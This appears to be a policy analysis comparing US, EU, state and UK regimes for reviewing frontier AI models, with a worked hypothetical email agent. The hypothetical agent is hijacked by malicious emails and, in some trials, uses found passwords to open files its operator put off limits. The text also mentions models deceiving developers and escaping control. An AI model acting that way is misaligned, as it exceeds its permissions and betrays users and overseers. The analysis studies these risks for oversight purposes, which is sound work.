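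1. In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without any new law.
2. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when the government asked, and launched it broadly after the government agreed.
3. Other developers can see what a refusal might cost them.
4. Therefore, developers now need the government's permission in practice, which is what a licence is.

The first two premises are well supported. The third is plausible, but it doesn't show why OpenAI agreed. A developer may want to stay on good terms with officials, or may think that defenders should get a model first, as OpenAI evidently did with GPT-6 Cyber. Both cases also predate the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. If a developer declined a request, released its model anyway and faced no penalty, the charge would look much weaker.

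Section 3(c) doesn't restrict export controls, so Conner overstates the legal case when he says that the export controls contradicted it. His point about their practical effect is stronger. De Mooy explains that an executive order can't create new penalties unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted, so any pressure on a developer to cooperate has to come from elsewhere, and the threat of an export control would be enough.

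Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to unchecked discretion. In his example, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

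### How much has to be secret

Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy because, he argues, there is little to hide so far. He compares today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to make safe. Since nobody can yet certify a model as safe, he thinks the framework's real use is to show the government what is coming. That knowledge could help with both cyberattacks and cyberdefence, so officials would want to keep it private.

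This fits the order, which has no pass mark. If the review is mainly a way of gathering intelligence, the public shouldn't take a completed review as a sign that a model is secure. Companies may still present it that way. De Mooy suggests that the chance to advertise a completed review could be one of the incentives the government offers companies to take part.

There are also reasons to keep the tests flexible. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve its Zero Energy range, but two models did so before the year ended. If Congress had written a similar test into law, the law would already need changing. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train a model to score just below the threshold.

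These are good reasons to hide the test questions and revise them often, but not to hide what triggers a review or how long it can last. De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades listed the encryption key lengths that trigger controls, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She would also let a model go on sale when the review period ends, unless officials cite a legal power to stop it, and would give developers written reasons and a chance to appeal.

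Hacking ability is harder to specify than a key length, but officials could publish a description in words, as OpenAI does for its High level. The government did something similar in December, when it published its conclusion about the cryptography discoveries but withheld the details, The Paypers reported.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models are above it. It proposes that research centres with existing Defense Department contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision.

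That would partly answer Representative Josh Gottheimer, who says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The research centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

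### What the EU requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Because this threshold is public, a developer can work out whether a model will exceed it before training ends, without asking an intelligence agency. But De Mooy warns that the amount of computing is only a screening test, since later training can add new abilities with little extra computing. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, then uses another 10²³ to teach it to hack. The total is 9.1 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold, although the model may be far more dangerous than before.

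Developers above the threshold must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act is binding, and most large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code lists four risks to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

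The EU therefore treats model theft and model misuse as separate problems. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes the same division, with a tier system for the four risks and a separate chapter on security. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, includes both subjects in its title. The code expects protection against theft by at least non-state attackers and dishonest insiders, which is close to the third of RAND's five levels.

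The developer does most of the testing, normally with some help from independent evaluators. It writes a report before putting the model on the market and sends the report to the EU's AI Office, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

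### State laws and the UK institute

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It is concerned with "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

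- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The second item leaves out much of what people mean by cybersecurity risk. If a gang directs every step of an attack and uses a model only to write the code, the attack may not count, however much damage it does. A theft of $900 million by an agent acting alone also doesn't count unless it hurts enough people.

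Large developers in California must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. The state doesn't test models or approve releases, but it can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. Breaking its own published framework counts as a violation, so a developer that makes vague promises runs less legal risk than one that makes strict ones.

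Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The version that legislators passed in 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. OpenAI names an Illinois measure, SB 315, alongside the New York and California laws.

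Britain has no equivalent law. AISI tests models that developers agree to share. It can examine their hacking ability, their safeguards and whether they act outside their instructions, but it can't stop a release. It often publishes its findings, but sometimes long after the decision to release. Its report on GPT-6 Astra and Zero Energy came out three months after OpenAI launched the model.

| | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | UK institute |
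|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hacking ability above a classified threshold, if the developer takes part | Over 10²⁵ training calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations; main duties also need over $500 million in revenue | The developer's agreement |
| What reviewers assess | Hacking ability | Four systemic risks and protection of the model | Catastrophic risk and protection of unreleased weights | Hacking ability, safeguards and other behaviour |
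| Who tests | Government, led by the NSA | Developer, normally with outside evaluators | Developer | AISI |
| Time | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Report due before release, no waiting period | Report due by release, no waiting period | As agreed |
| What the public sees | Nothing required | Summaries where necessary | The developer's framework and report | Some results |
| After a bad result | Order doesn't say | Commission can restrict the model or impose a fine | No power to stop release; fines for breaking duties | No legal consequence |

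### Promises and bills at the end of 2026

By December, the US government had added promises about control, the meaning of "security" that section 3 leaves out. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

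The accord is voluntary, so its value depends on what the auditors can see. That access can vary widely, as a separate OpenAI scheme shows. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced that staff from four organisations would become embedded assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

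Several members of Congress want binding rules:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced by Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would make NSA review mandatory for covered models. It would examine help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as serious cyber threats. Reviews could last 30 days, with one extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.
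- Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.
- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that three of its four triggers don't require anyone to have suffered harm.

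The first bill would settle several of De Mooy's questions, including what happens when time runs out. As MeriTalk describes the bill, its reviews would cover what a model could help people do, but not how easily an attacker could hijack the model or how often it exceeded its instructions. The FRONTIER Act's triggers would be more useful for control, because a company could learn from an agent's misconduct before the agent injured anyone.

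Democrats, who will control Congress from January, want guardrails on AI, and some Republicans may support them. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Proposals for a common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, suggested that the United States treat frontier models as it treats nuclear materials and dangerous germs. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and on the safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

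Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. They would check that safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. The proposal would limit the examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation, so a model's answers about politics presumably wouldn't affect its level. Companies could be liable for the resulting harm if they knowingly hid serious risks in AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use in high-risk missions.

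Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed something similar in August. Under its blueprint (ARI, 2026), the government would set binding standards and use its own examiners to check every developer. Accredited private firms would join them later, once there was a market that developers couldn't capture. In May, the group had suggested a milder penalty. Developers whose models failed a security review would lose access to government contracts, according to CNA.

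A published scale would solve the problem of each developer defining its own levels. It would also be more stable than the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak ratings, which become more lenient as other tools improve. A model's level would not drop because another developer had released a more dangerous one.

The comparison with nuclear materials is weaker. Regulators can classify a nuclear site largely by measuring how much radioactive material it holds, but the hazard from a model depends on its tools, its safeguards and who is using it, all of which can change in a day.

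The proposal also doesn't explain how to combine three hazards on one scale. Suppose the levels run from 1 to 4, and a model scores 1 for weapons, 1 for cyberattacks and 3 for loss of control. The average is about 1.7, which would suggest light precautions and hide the loss-of-control risk. Using the highest score avoids this, but a "level 3" label alone wouldn't show which safeguards the company needs. Tighter security around the weights, for example, would do little about an agent that ignores its instructions. Separate levels for each hazard would be clearer, and each could have its own safeguards.

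### One model under every set of rules

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Sparrow to manage people's email and calendars. Training takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. Sparrow has three notable properties:

- Its cyber skills are modest. It solves simple hacking puzzles but has never finished a cyber range.
- It resists prompt injection badly. One malicious email in ten hijacks it.
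- It has a record of exceeding instructions. In 3 of 200 internal trials, it used passwords it had found to open files that its operator had put off limits.

The table shows who would review Sparrow before release. The last column shows what would change if Sparrow gained expert hacking skills but was otherwise the same.

| Rules | Who reviews Sparrow | For what | If it became an expert hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
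| Executive Order 14409 | Probably nobody | Nothing, if it is below the threshold | The government, for hacking ability, if the company takes part |
| White House accord, if the company signed | An internal team and an outside auditor | Model safety, including unexpected access to systems | Same reviewers, with more damage possible from each lapse |
| EU AI Act and code | The company, normally with outside evaluators | Mainly loss of control, and protection of the model | Same reviewers, with cyber offence as a main concern |
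| California's SB 53 | The company | Catastrophic risk | Same reviewer, with autonomous cyberattacks as a main concern |
| UK institute | AISI, if the company agrees | Whatever they agree to test | Same reviewer, with more reason to test |
| Chinese standard, if offered there | The company or an assessor it hires, before filing | 31 risks, mostly in its answers, plus records of security measures | No change |
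| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA, if the rules cover Sparrow | Help with cyberattacks and weapons | Release more likely to depend on NSA recommendations |
| Common hazard scale (proposal) | Federal examiners | Mainly loss of control, and protection from theft and misuse | Same reviewers, with a higher level for cyberattacks |

The first row differs most between an ordinary Sparrow and an expert one. An ordinary Sparrow could go on sale without the NSA seeing it, although the company would have to ask to be certain that it was below the threshold. An expert Sparrow would be a covered frontier model, and the government could examine it for up to 30 days before any bank or power company received it. Most of the other rules already apply to Sparrow because of its size or its maker, so extra skill affects what reviewers look for more than it affects who reviews the model.

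Fixing Sparrow's tendency to open forbidden files would give European evaluators, the accord's auditors and the proposed federal examiners less to worry about, but it would not change how the order treats the model.

Hijacking through malicious emails is the weakness most likely to hurt Sparrow's customers, but it has the least effect on these reviews. Each malicious email has a one-in-ten chance of hijacking the model, so if a customer receives 20, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Cutting the success rate to one in a thousand would lower that chance to about 2%, but it wouldn't change any entry in the table. The EU requires developers to attack their own models to find systemic risks, but a leaked bank statement isn't a systemic risk. Under the Chinese standard, developers should monitor for injection attacks, but there is no maximum success rate. CAISI has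 measured how easily attackers can hijack agents, including DeepSeek's, but American developers take part in its tests by choice.

A covered Sparrow could spread faster than an ordinary one because the order encourages agencies to provide covered models to rural hospitals and community banks. A review of Sparrow's hacking ability wouldn't reveal that one malicious email in ten could take control of it.
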